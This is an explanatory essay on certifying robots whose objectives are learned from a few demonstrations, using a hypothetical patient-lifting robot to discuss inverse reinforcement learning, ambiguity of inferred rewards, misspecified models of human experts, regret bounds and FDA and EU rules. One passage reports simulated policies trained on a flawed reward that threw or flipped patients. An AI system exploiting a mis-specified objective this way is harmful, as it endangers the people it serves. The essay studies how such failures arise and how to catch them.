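# Certifying machines whose objectives are learned from a few demonstrations

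## What is a machine with a learned objective, and what would a certificate say about it?

Learning from demonstration gives a machine a skill without step-by-step programming. A person performs the task several times, sensors record the situations and the person's actions, and an algorithm turns the recordings into a controller. Engineers use the method when a task is easy to show but hard to write down, such as tying a suture or helping someone sit up in bed. In one branch of the field, the algorithm also works out what the person was trying to achieve, and the machine then acts to achieve it. Such a machine has a learned objective. Nobody wrote this objective down, which complicates certification, because certifiers ordinarily compare a product with a written statement of what it should do.

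In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Brown and Niekum imagined a hospital robot that had learned from demonstrations to lift patients out of bed, and asked what its makers should know before letting it near a patient. They proposed a high-confidence bound on how far the robot's way of lifting falls short of the best possible way, judged by the expert's own goals. If the bound exceeded an agreed amount, the robot could ask for more demonstrations. The job is worth automating because moving people between bed and chair is among the most physically hazardous tasks that care staff do, according to Miller, Almheiri and colleagues in *Into My Arms* (2026).

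### Situations, actions and objectives

Brown and Niekum describe such tasks with a standard model, the Markov decision process. At each moment the robot is in a state, which describes where its arms are, how the patient is lying, and how hard each hand presses. The robot takes an action, such as a small change in its joint angles, which leads to each possible next state with some probability. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them.

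The objective, or reward function, gives every situation a number, higher for better. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, R is the objective, and s₀, s₁, s₂ are successive situations. E means the average over chance, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Regret is the gap between a policy's value and the highest value any policy could reach.

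Brown and Niekum, like much of the field, write the objective as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable things such as pressure on the skin or time taken. Learning the objective then means learning the weights. An invented example with two features shows how much the weights matter. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better.

| | Pressure cost | Time cost | Total if pressure weighs 0.8 and time 0.2 | Total if pressure weighs 0.2 and time 0.8 |
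|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick lift | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Slow lift | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For a nurse who cares mostly about pressure, the slow lift is best and the quick one has a regret of 0.22. Swapping the weights makes the quick lift best, with zero regret, even though the movements are the same in both columns.

### Inferring the aim or copying the movement

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights that make sense of the expert's demonstrated choices. In the version Brown and Niekum use, an objective is more plausible when it scores the expert's actions higher than the alternatives. A planning algorithm then computes a policy for the inferred objective. Many objectives usually fit the same demonstrations, so the method yields a range of candidates rather than one.

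Behaviour cloning learns to predict what the expert did in each situation, without inferring an objective. The method is simpler, but it copies whatever is in the recordings, including things nobody meant to teach. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, encountered this problem when training a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. Each recording began with a pause before the operator moved, with a median length of 2.8 seconds. One type of policy hardly ever started moving until Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data. An algorithm that inferred the operator's objective would have had a basis for ignoring the pauses, since waiting does nothing to get a ball into a basket.

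A cloned policy is trained on a mathematical objective, but that objective concerns the recordings. *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention* (Miyake, Saito and colleagues, 2024) describes a humanoid robot that learned to raise a mannequin from lying to sitting. Training minimised the error in predicting the next camera image, joint angles and joint torques. No term represented a patient's comfort, so any gentleness the robot learned came from the way the operator happened to move.

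### What today's robots and medical systems do

These machines mostly learn by copying demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, calls it the most common way to learn to turn camera images into robot movements. Large pretrained robot models follow the same pattern. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Its makers first train it on a large pool of recordings, often from many robots, and users then adjust it, or "fine-tune" it, with demonstrations of the job at hand. Behaviour cloning is also the usual method for fine-tuning, according to *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026). Some newer systems also learn from their own attempts, as the survey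 *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) describes.

Miyake and colleagues' humanoid is the existing robot most similar to the patient-lifting robot. An operator wearing motion-capture sensors steered it through nine demonstrations, three at each of three bed heights. One hand steadied a mannequin's legs while the other slid under its neck and raised its upper body. On its own, the robot then succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at the bed heights it had trained on and 27 of 30 at other heights. With an earlier network design trained on the same recordings, it failed all 60 trials and often hit the mannequin's head. These are good results from nine demonstrations, but every trial used the same 8-kilogram mannequin.

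Carrying someone to a wheelchair is harder, and Miller and colleagues did it without demonstrations. They wrote a reward by hand and let a simulated robot improve by trial and error. The real robot then replayed the movements and moved a 15-kilogram mannequin from bed to wheelchair, although some replays failed. Its motors limit it to about 35 kilograms. Stronger arms exist, but *CART-MPC (2025)* reports that safety concerns and their size have kept them out of everyday care. A robot that learns the full lift from nurses and performs it on patients therefore remains hypothetical, although most of its parts already exist.

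It also matters in practice who would give the demonstrations. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, had care providers teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits to a home, without live feedback from a robotics expert. Teaching a robot on a hospital ward would be more like this than like teaching it in a laboratory with its designers in the room.

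Surgical robots learn by imitation too. *SurgVIL (2026)* describes two systems, SRT and SRT-H, that learned manipulation tasks on the da Vinci surgical robot, and names data collection as the main bottleneck. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution (2026)* avoids this bottleneck by fitting recorders to surgeons' ordinary instruments. After training on 849 demonstrations from live animals, its system completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits under shared autonomy, in which a human keeps part of the control.

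Systems that infer an objective are rarer outside research. Knowledge-based planning software for radiotherapy, such as Varian's RapidPlan, comes close. It fits a model to a clinic's past treatment plans and uses it to propose dose goals for the next patient, which an optimiser then tries to meet. Brown (2020) argued in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning had not spread further because most of the algorithms gave no practical assessment of safety, often needed many demonstrations, and took a great deal of computing.

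### How many demonstrations, and what pretraining adds

Zhang and Deng put the usual number of demonstrations on the target robot at tens to hundreds. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations (2025)* treats 20 per task as a small number for a real arm. How well a robot performs after a given number of demonstrations depends heavily on the model. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned six pretrained models on a simulated benchmark. On one suite of ten short tasks, five of the six succeeded 97–99% of the time after training on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations for the whole suite, about five per task, the same five succeeded between 31% and 94% of the time. Models that perform almost equally well with plenty of data can therefore perform very differently with only a few demonstrations, which is all a hospital would have.

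Pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling (2025)* tested a policy pretrained on videos of people in simulation. It reached 46% success with 5 robot demonstrations and 88% with 50, while a policy trained from scratch on 50 reached 70.5%. The TRI LBM Team pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot recordings. In simulation, new tasks then needed less than 30% of the demonstrations that training from scratch required for similar performance. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, the pretrained policy used 15% of the data and beat a from-scratch policy that used all of it. The difference is largest for fine finger work, where *CogACT2 (2026)* reports 53.3% success on unscrewing a bottle cap and 60.0% on picking up a playing card, compared with zero on both without pretraining.

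The advantage of pretraining can fade as demonstrations are added. In Cowling's experiment, a large pretrained model succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, while a small network trained from scratch succeeded once. By 100 demonstrations, the small network succeeded in 37 of 40 and the pretrained model had levelled off near 70%. Cowling tested only one task on one arm. Training length was also fixed, so the plateau may partly reflect too little training. The kind of demonstration matters too. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation (2026)* summarises earlier findings that further recordings of the same object in the same place help less and less, while wider coverage helps a policy generalise. For the lifting robot, that would mean recording more kinds of patient and bed before recording more repetitions with the same ones.

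Saying these machines learn from "a few demonstrations" is therefore slightly misleading. A machine may learn from nine or fifty recordings of the task in addition to a million recordings of something else. The large pool plausibly supplies general competence, such as how to close fingers around an object or recover from a slip. It is much less likely to show what nurses want during a lift, so the machine still depends on the few demonstrations for that. The experiments above cannot settle the point, because they measure how well a robot does a job whose definition nobody disputes, using tests the researchers wrote in advance, such as getting a ball in a basket within 30 seconds or meeting a goal condition in a simulator.

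### Who would certify the lifting robot

Several kinds of organisation would be involved in certification. Standards bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write technical requirements but do not certify products themselves. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a webinar on how makers can get planned updates authorised in advance, lists the three main routes to market. In a 510(k) notification, the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request covers new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval covers the riskiest devices.

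In the European Union, by contrast, no government agency approves most medical devices. Independent organisations called notified bodies, which national authorities designate, assess the riskier classes, and the makers of most lowest-risk devices declare conformity on their own responsibility. Makers of most ordinary machinery do the same. "Certificate" is a loose word for these outcomes, since the FDA uses the terms clearing, granting or approving, and a self-declaration is only the maker's signature. But in every case somebody vouches for a claim about the machine, and that claim needs to be clear.

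### Two claims that one certificate can confuse

Suppose nurses on a short-staffed ward record the demonstrations. They hurry, so the robot infers that time matters four times as much as pressure and performs the quick lift from the table above. Its regret is zero under the learned objective, because no policy could do better, but 0.22 when measured by what the nurses care about on a normal day.

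A certificate could truthfully state that this hurried robot pursues its objective extremely well, because the robot passes what engineers call verification, a check that a system meets its specification. But it fails validation, which checks that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys techniques that aim to prove that a policy satisfies a precise logical specification. One of them, model checking, explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system and either confirms that all of them comply or produces one that does not. Other techniques give each run a score. For example, Miyake and colleagues counted a reach as successful only if torque at the robot's wrist stayed under 1 newton-metre, and a formal specification could set the same limit.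 A run that peaked at 0.7 would then pass with a margin of 0.3, and one that peaked at 1.2 would fail by 0.2.

The proof does not establish whether 1 newton-metre at the wrist is the right limit for a frail person with a sore shoulder. Manganaris and colleagues concede that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous until someone writes the specification down. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, similarly finds that formal checks can give real guarantees, but only where the written criteria, the estimates of the robot's situation and the assumed physics represent the task accurately. Human judges come closest to what people intend, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree.

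Miller and colleagues give an example of a wrongly specified reward. A common reward for moving objects measures only how far the object still is from its destination, so a robot can do well by throwing the object. In the harder of their two simulated patient transfers, they trained a comparison policy on such a reward five times. One run carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, one flipped the person through a full circle, and one succeeded. The researchers then changed the reward so that progress towards the wheelchair earned almost nothing unless the robot kept the person close in its arms, and the throwing stopped. They could fix the fault because the failure was obvious and they could read the reward. A fault would be harder to notice in a learned objective that put slightly too little weight on skin pressure, because the lifts would look fine.

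A machine that only copies its demonstrations has no inferred objective to verify. An examiner can check that the policy reproduces the demonstrations or meets a separate performance requirement, and validation then has to establish whether doing so is what patients and staff need. Brown and Niekum point out that their bound on regret works for any policy, however its makers obtained it, so an examiner could still infer a range of plausible objectives from the same recordings and score the copied policy against each of them. This is probably the best use of inverse reinforcement learning in certification today, as a tool for the examiner, even when the robot was not trained with it.

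The bound also partly addresses validation, since it does not rely on a single inferred objective. It still assumes that the list of features contains everything the nurses care about, and that the nurses were at least trying to act on those features. If dignity is not on the list, no weight can represent it. Checking these assumptions requires talking to nurses and patients, because the demonstrations cannot test them.

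### What the law means by an objective

Legal definitions of AI differ in how they describe a system's objectives. The FDA webinar defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, describes a system that infers how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The American wording closely follows a definition adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU used the revised text.

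The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition distinguish explicit from implicit objectives. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function to minimise. Implicit objectives are goals that nobody stated but that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may arise from the training data. The lifting robot's objective closely fits the implicit kind, whether the robot infers weights or copies movements. The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its maker has in mind. A robot intended to lift patients safely can have a rather different objective.

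The FDA's phrase fits the lifting robot less well. On a generous reading, humans define the robot's objective because they chose the demonstrations, the features and the learning algorithm. On a strict reading, they defined only a procedure for finding an objective, and the procedure found one that no human has ever stated. The strict reading describes what happens more accurately, but it would have the odd result of excluding a robot from the definition of AI because it learned its objective. A regulator would surely adopt the generous reading, and a lifting robot sold for patient care would be a medical device in any case. But the generous reading assumes what a validator would need to establish, that the objective inside the machine is the one its teachers had.

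Both definitions determine which products the rules cover, and the European one is just more explicit that people may have to discover a product's objective after the fact. Neither requires a maker to prove that the objective is the right one. Any duty to do so has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the requirement that a device be safe and effective for its intended use.

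## Why do demonstrations leave the objective uncertain?

The hurried robot learned the wrong weights because its teachers were short of time, but the weights would have been uncertain even with more time. A demonstration only shows which actions an expert chose, and many objectives lead to the same choices. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The objectives that fit always include one that scores every situation zero, since every action is optimal when all scores are equal. A robot that adopted this objective would have zero regret by its own measure, whatever it did to a patient.

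### What a single choice rules out

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define the consistent reward set of a policy as all the objectives under which that policy is optimal. The set has a simple shape when the objective is a weighted sum of features. Let w stand for the weights, and let Φ(s, a) stand for the average discounted total of each feature when the expert takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. If the expert chose a when b was also possible, a must score at least as well:

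w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each inequality of this kind divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side, called a half-space. The consistent reward set is the intersection of these half-spaces. Every boundary passes through zero, so the zero objective always remains in the set.

Suppose a lift gets one penalty point per second plus w points for each newton of force above a comfortable level. A nurse takes 30 seconds with no excess force when 20 seconds with 10 newtons of excess was possible. The slow lift gets 30 points and the quick one gets 20 + 10w, so the nurse's choice shows only that w is greater than 1. The next patient is heavier, and the robot has to choose between 60 seconds with no excess and 20 seconds with 15 newtons. The two lifts get the same penalty when 60 = 20 + 15w, or w is about 2.67. The slow lift is better if w is above that value and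 the quick one is better if w is below it, and the nurse's demonstration is consistent with both.

| Value of w | Cost of 60 s, no excess | Cost of 20 s, 15 N excess | Better lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60 | 42.5 | Quick |
| 2.67 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | Gentle |

All three values of w fit the demonstration. If the nurse's true value is 4 and the robot learns 1.5, it will use the quick lift on the heavier patient, with a regret of 20 points. Comparing the robot with the demonstration would not reveal the error, because the robot makes the same choice for the first patient as the nurse did.

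Setting the penalty for a second at one point had already excluded many objectives. If both penalties are unknown, the nurse's choice shows only that a newton is penalised at least as much as a second. Both penalties could then be zero, or the nurse could enjoy long lifts and be indifferent to force. Designers have to exclude such objectives by assumption. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the objective that separates the expert's behaviour most widely from the alternatives. In this example the gap between the two lifts is 10w − 10, which grows with w, so their rule would choose the largest w the designer allowed. The robot would then probably be gentle with the heavier patient, but because of the designer's upper limit rather than the nurse's choice.

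### Too few demonstrations

More data can remove some of the uncertainty. If the nurse also prefers 20 seconds with 2 newtons of excess to 30 seconds with none, w must be below 5, but the range from 1 to 5 still includes values on both sides of 2.67. A preference for 50 seconds with no excess over 20 seconds with 10 newtons would put w above 3, and therefore above 2.67. Repeating the original choice a hundred times would not narrow the range, at least if the nurse always picks the better lift.

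The number of recordings is therefore a poor measure of how much they reveal about the objective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies a related problem, uneven supervision, in which people's input teaches a robot much more about some features than others. Skilled teachers can make this worse. Recordings of a nurse who never uses excess force set only lower limits on w, because they never include a case where saving time was worth some force.

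### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

Suppose an observer could watch the expert forever and learn exactly how often the expert takes each action in each situation. Many objectives would still fit. One reason is reward shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

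Here s′ is the next situation, and h can assign any number to each situation. If h gives 10 to "sitting on the edge of the bed" and 0 to everything else, the robot gains 10 points when the patient reaches that position and loses them when the patient leaves it. Over a whole lift, these gains and losses cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the lift started. The new objective therefore produces exactly the same behaviour as the old one, even though it appears to reward sitting up.

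*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the objective remains undetermined. It assumes a slightly random expert who takes better actions more often, so the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. An observer can still assign any long-run value to each situation and find exactly one objective that produces both those values and the observed behaviour. With n situations and k actions, an objective consists of n × k numbers, but the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. For 1,000 situations and 10 actions, there are 10,000 unknowns and 9,000 constraints, which leaves 1,000 numbers free.

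Demonstrations leave the objective uncertain because a choice reflects both immediate rewards and future prospects. A nurse who raises the head of the bed first may value that position for the patient's comfort, or only because it makes the next step easier.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended this analysis to continuous situations and actions, such as those of robot arms. They found that two kinds of ambiguity remain, shaping and changes to the objective in situations the expert never reaches. The second kind matters a great deal for safety. Skalse and colleagues show that if the expert always acts optimally, the recordings leave the objective almost unconstrained in unvisited situations, ruling out only objectives that make those situations attractive enough to draw the expert in. For example, recordings of good nurses can show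 that they avoid letting a patient slide halfway off the mattress, but not which way of recovering from it they would consider least bad.

Watching experts under different conditions can remove the shaping ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two experts with the same objective determines that objective, up to an added constant that never affects a choice, if their environments respond differently enough to their actions or if the experts discount the future at suitably different rates. A shaping bonus that cancels in one setting then affects behaviour in the other, so an observer can detect it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives further conditions, including for three experts and for two experts in the same environment who differ only in how they discount.

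For the lifting robot, different conditions could mean light and heavy patients, or fixed and powered beds. Varying the discount rate would be harder, since nobody can set a nurse's patience, and two nurses may not share an objective. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations need to be well conditioned. If the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the inferred objective.

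Using a short list of features also removes much of the freedom in choosing an objective that fits the demonstrations. For example, an objective based only on time and force cannot include a bonus for sitting up. But it also cannot include other things missing from the list, such as dignity.

### When the ambiguity is harmless, and when it is not

Much of this ambiguity never matters. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates ambiguity if every objective that fits the data leads to the same result. The robot's bonus for sitting up is harmless in this sense, because the robot lifts exactly as it would without the bonus. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for two common models of a noisy expert, any objective that fits unlimited data ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. An examiner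 could then ignore the remaining ambiguity if the model of the expert is right and the robot works in the setting where the experts taught it.

The second condition can fail on a new ward. Suppose a quick pull makes the patient slip one time in ten, and the nurses' behaviour implies an average penalty of 1 point for a quick pull. One objective deducts 1 point for every quick pull. Another deducts 10 points only when the patient slips, which also averages 1 point per quick pull. If a slow pull has a penalty of 2 points and never causes a slip, the quick pull is better under both objectives, and no recording from this ward can distinguish them. On a ward with smoother sheets, where a quick pull makes the patient slip four times in ten, its average penalty under the second objective rises to 4 points, so the slow pull becomes better. A robot that had learned the first objective would still pull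 quickly.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the environment responds differently in use than in training, even in a single situation, some objectives that fit the training data perfectly lead to the wrong behaviour. Some of these are as far from the true objective as the researchers' measure of distance allows. New hardware can have the same effect as a new ward, since a stronger or slower arm changes what each command does.

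A change in how the robot plans can also cause trouble, because shaping bonuses cancel only at the discount factor that the learning algorithm assumed. If that factor was 0.99 and the robot plans with 0.90, it gains 9.9 points for sitting the patient up and loses only 9 for laying them down one step later. The robot would gain a net 0.9 points each time it did both.

These worst-case theorems prove that some objectives that fit the demonstrations are bad, but an algorithm need not choose one of them. The strongest version also depends on objectives that score what happens after an action. Cao and colleagues score only situations and actions. This narrows the theorem, but the robot can still go wrong on the new ward, because shaping can still include the penalty for a slip in the penalty for a pull, weighted by the old ward's slip rate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*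 (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that objectives can transfer even when the data do not fully identify them, if the training environments differ in the right way.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) split the error in a new setting into two parts. One part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias from aspects of the objective that matter in the new setting but that no training setting reveals. More demonstrations in the same settings do not reduce this bias, but a better selection of settings can.

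The researchers tested this on small simulated problems with 20 situations and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured its worst regret across 1,000 new settings. In one test, the ten available training settings differed from each other by similar amounts. In the other, some differed more than others.

| How the method learned | Worst regret × 100, similar differences | Worst regret × 100, uneven differences |
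|---|---|---|
| Inferred an objective from one setting | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied actions from one setting | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred an objective from all ten settings in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred an objective from settings the algorithm selected | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In this experiment, an inferred objective transferred to new settings worse than copied actions did when all the demonstrations came from one setting. It transferred better only when the demonstrations came from varied settings, and in the harder test the advantage was small until the algorithm chose which settings to use. Researchers often cite better transfer as a reason to infer an objective instead of copying actions.

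In a separate experiment with mazes, the algorithm surprisingly often asked for demonstrations in mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the other locations were equally valuable. For a hospital, this suggests recording what nurses do when a normal lift is impossible. However, the experts in these experiments were simulated and behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, which real nurses will not do.

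### A wrong model of the expert

To infer an objective from actions, an algorithm needs a model of how people turn their aims into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this model a planner and shows that any objective can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. A nurse who lifts patients gently could want to be gentle and plan well, want nothing and act out of fixed habit, or want to hurt patients and always pick the action that hurts them least. Without assumptions about the planner, an algorithm can infer nothing about the objective from behaviour, which the paper calls a no-free-lunch result.

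They argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the objective. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The malicious explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the signs of both the planner and the objective. Watching the nurse in more environments does not help either, although it does help with shaping. Algorithms need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply.

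Regulators don't need to worry about the malicious nurse. People share many assumptions about each other, and it is reasonable to build these into an algorithm. But the recordings cannot confirm those assumptions or the list of features, so a certifier needs to know how wrong the assumptions can be before they do damage.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, also called the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). A higher β means a more consistent expert. Suppose the nurse chooses the 30-second gentle lift nine times out of ten. The model gives β(10w − 10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the designer assumes that β is 0.1, w is 3.2 and the robot will lift the heavier patient gently. If the designer assumes that β is 0.2, w is 2.1 and the robot will choose the quick lift for that patient.

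This error arises because the designer fixed one of the two weights in advance, and it is avoidable. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this model, a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies if the algorithm can learn the whole objective. In the example, the algorithm would have to learn the weight on each second as well as the weight on each newton, from enough different choices. A wrong β would then scale both weights by the same factor, so their ratio would stay correct.

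The model tolerates no other error if the aim is to rank every policy correctly. Finding the best policy for the same environment is easier, because it is enough that in every situation the expert sometimes takes each action and takes the best ones most often. Nurses on a short-staffed ward could fail even this condition, since hurrying may lead them to use the worse lift more often than the better one. Models that assume an optimal expert tolerate no error at all.

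Skalse and Abate also find that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of how the patient and bed respond, can make the inferred objective differ from the true one by at least half the maximum possible distance. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the objectives it produces.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the objective, but their proof needs an expert who behaves oddly on exactly the recorded actions. They then add a smoothness condition, which says roughly that if increasing a weight makes an action less likely, increasing it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the weights is at most a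 constant times the gap between the assumed and real behaviour, so a better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error.

They also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred objective fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. The objective was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the experiment provides little evidence about objectives with many competing features.

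The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one objective, which sets aside the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results on discounting and dynamics. Their formula can also guarantee almost nothing. For example, if the true discount factor is 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99, with ten actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula only limits the gap between assumed and real behaviour to 1,000. The experiments are better grounds for optimism than the formula, but they cover only a few simple games.

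In practice, the most worrying errors are probably systematic. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a short-sighted person who headed for a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good. Across their tests, using the wrong model of the person impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality even improved learning when the algorithm modelled them correctly.

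An algorithm can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that in the worst case this error leads a robot towards the opposite of the true objective. Suppose a nurse whose true w is 4 uses the 20-second lift with 15 newtons of excess because the slide sheet for the gentle lift is missing. An algorithm that assumes both lifts were possible will infer that w is below 2.67, and more recordings from the same ward will make it more confident. The maker could prevent this by recording which equipment and staff were available during each demonstration, which is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards.

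## How many demonstrations are enough?

A set of demonstrations is enough once it rules out the objectives under which the robot would do badly. The number needed depends on whether the set must rule out all of those objectives or only nearly all of the plausible ones. For small simulated tasks, researchers have put the number at more than a million demonstrations to rule out all of them, and fewer than ten to rule out nearly all of the plausible ones. Much of that difference comes from assumptions that a certifier would have to accept to use the smaller number.

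### Guarantees that hold for any weights

The oldest guarantee avoids the ambiguity of objectives altogether. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a robot does not need to know the expert's weights if it can match the expert's feature totals. If the nurses' lifts and the robot's lifts involve the same average pressure and take the same average time, they get the same score whatever the weights are. If the totals differ slightly, so do the scores. The demonstrations then have only one job, to give a good estimate of the expert's average totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many are sufficient:

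m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features, ε is the shortfall the user will tolerate, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the chance the user will accept that the guarantee fails. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert. If the calculations are exact and the features capture the true objective, their formula has 18 where Abbeel and Ng's has 2k. The table compares the two formulas for a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% chance of failure, and a tolerance of 1 point on a task where no policy can score above 10.

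| Number of features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,100 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 165,900 | 14,900 |

Halving the tolerance multiplies every number by four. No hospital will record 10,000 lifts to teach one robot, let alone 40,000.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the robot with the expert rather than with the best possible policy. Syed and Schapire point out that Abbeel and Ng's robot will be neither much better nor much worse than the expert. Their own method can do better than the expert if the designer knows whether more or less of each feature is better, for example that less pressure and less time are better. Neither method limits regret unless the nurses' lifts were already the best possible.

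The numbers are so large because the guarantee covers every possible weighting, including ones that the nurses' choices contradict. The formulas use the recordings only to estimate averages, without using what can be inferred from the alternatives the nurses turned down.

### Regret under each plausible objective

Brown and Niekum used that neglected information. Their method builds on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each objective before anyone has seen a demonstration. The demonstrations turn the prior into a posterior, in which objectives that explain the expert's choices well are more probable than before. The robot's makers can calculate a bound on regret in five steps.

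1. Calculate how well each candidate objective R explains the recordings. The probability that the expert takes action a in situation s is

   P(a | s, R) = exp(c × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the long-run total from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and the sum covers every available action b. This is the noisy-rationality model with c in place of β. Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the recorded actions gives the relative plausibility of R.

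2. Draw a sample of objectives from the posterior. A computer does this by taking a random walk through the possible weights, in which it spends more time among the more plausible ones. Brown and Niekum took 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which left about 495 objectives.

3. For each sampled objective, compute the regret the robot would have if that objective were the true one.

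4. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.

5. Take the regret at position Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up. N is the number of samples, α is the share of plausible objectives that the bound should cover, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the position is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st value. The 950th value would be a fair estimate of the regret that 95% of the plausible objectives stay below, but it could be too low by chance. Using the 961st value instead makes this unlikely.

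The procedure therefore involves two different figures of 95%. One is the share of plausible objectives that the bound covers, and the other concerns only luck in the computer's sampling, so neither is the probability that a lift will go well. The makers can raise the second figure as high as they like by running the computer longer.

The earlier nurse example shows how the bound changes with new information. Suppose her choices have shown that w, the penalty for each newton of excess force, lies between 1 and 5, and every value in that range is equally plausible. The robot must lift the heavier patient either in 60 seconds with no excess force or in 20 seconds with 15 newtons of excess force. The gentle lift has a regret of 22 points at w = 1.2, and only 5% of the plausible values of w are lower, so its bound is 22 points. The quick lift's bound is 32 points, its regret at w = 4.8.

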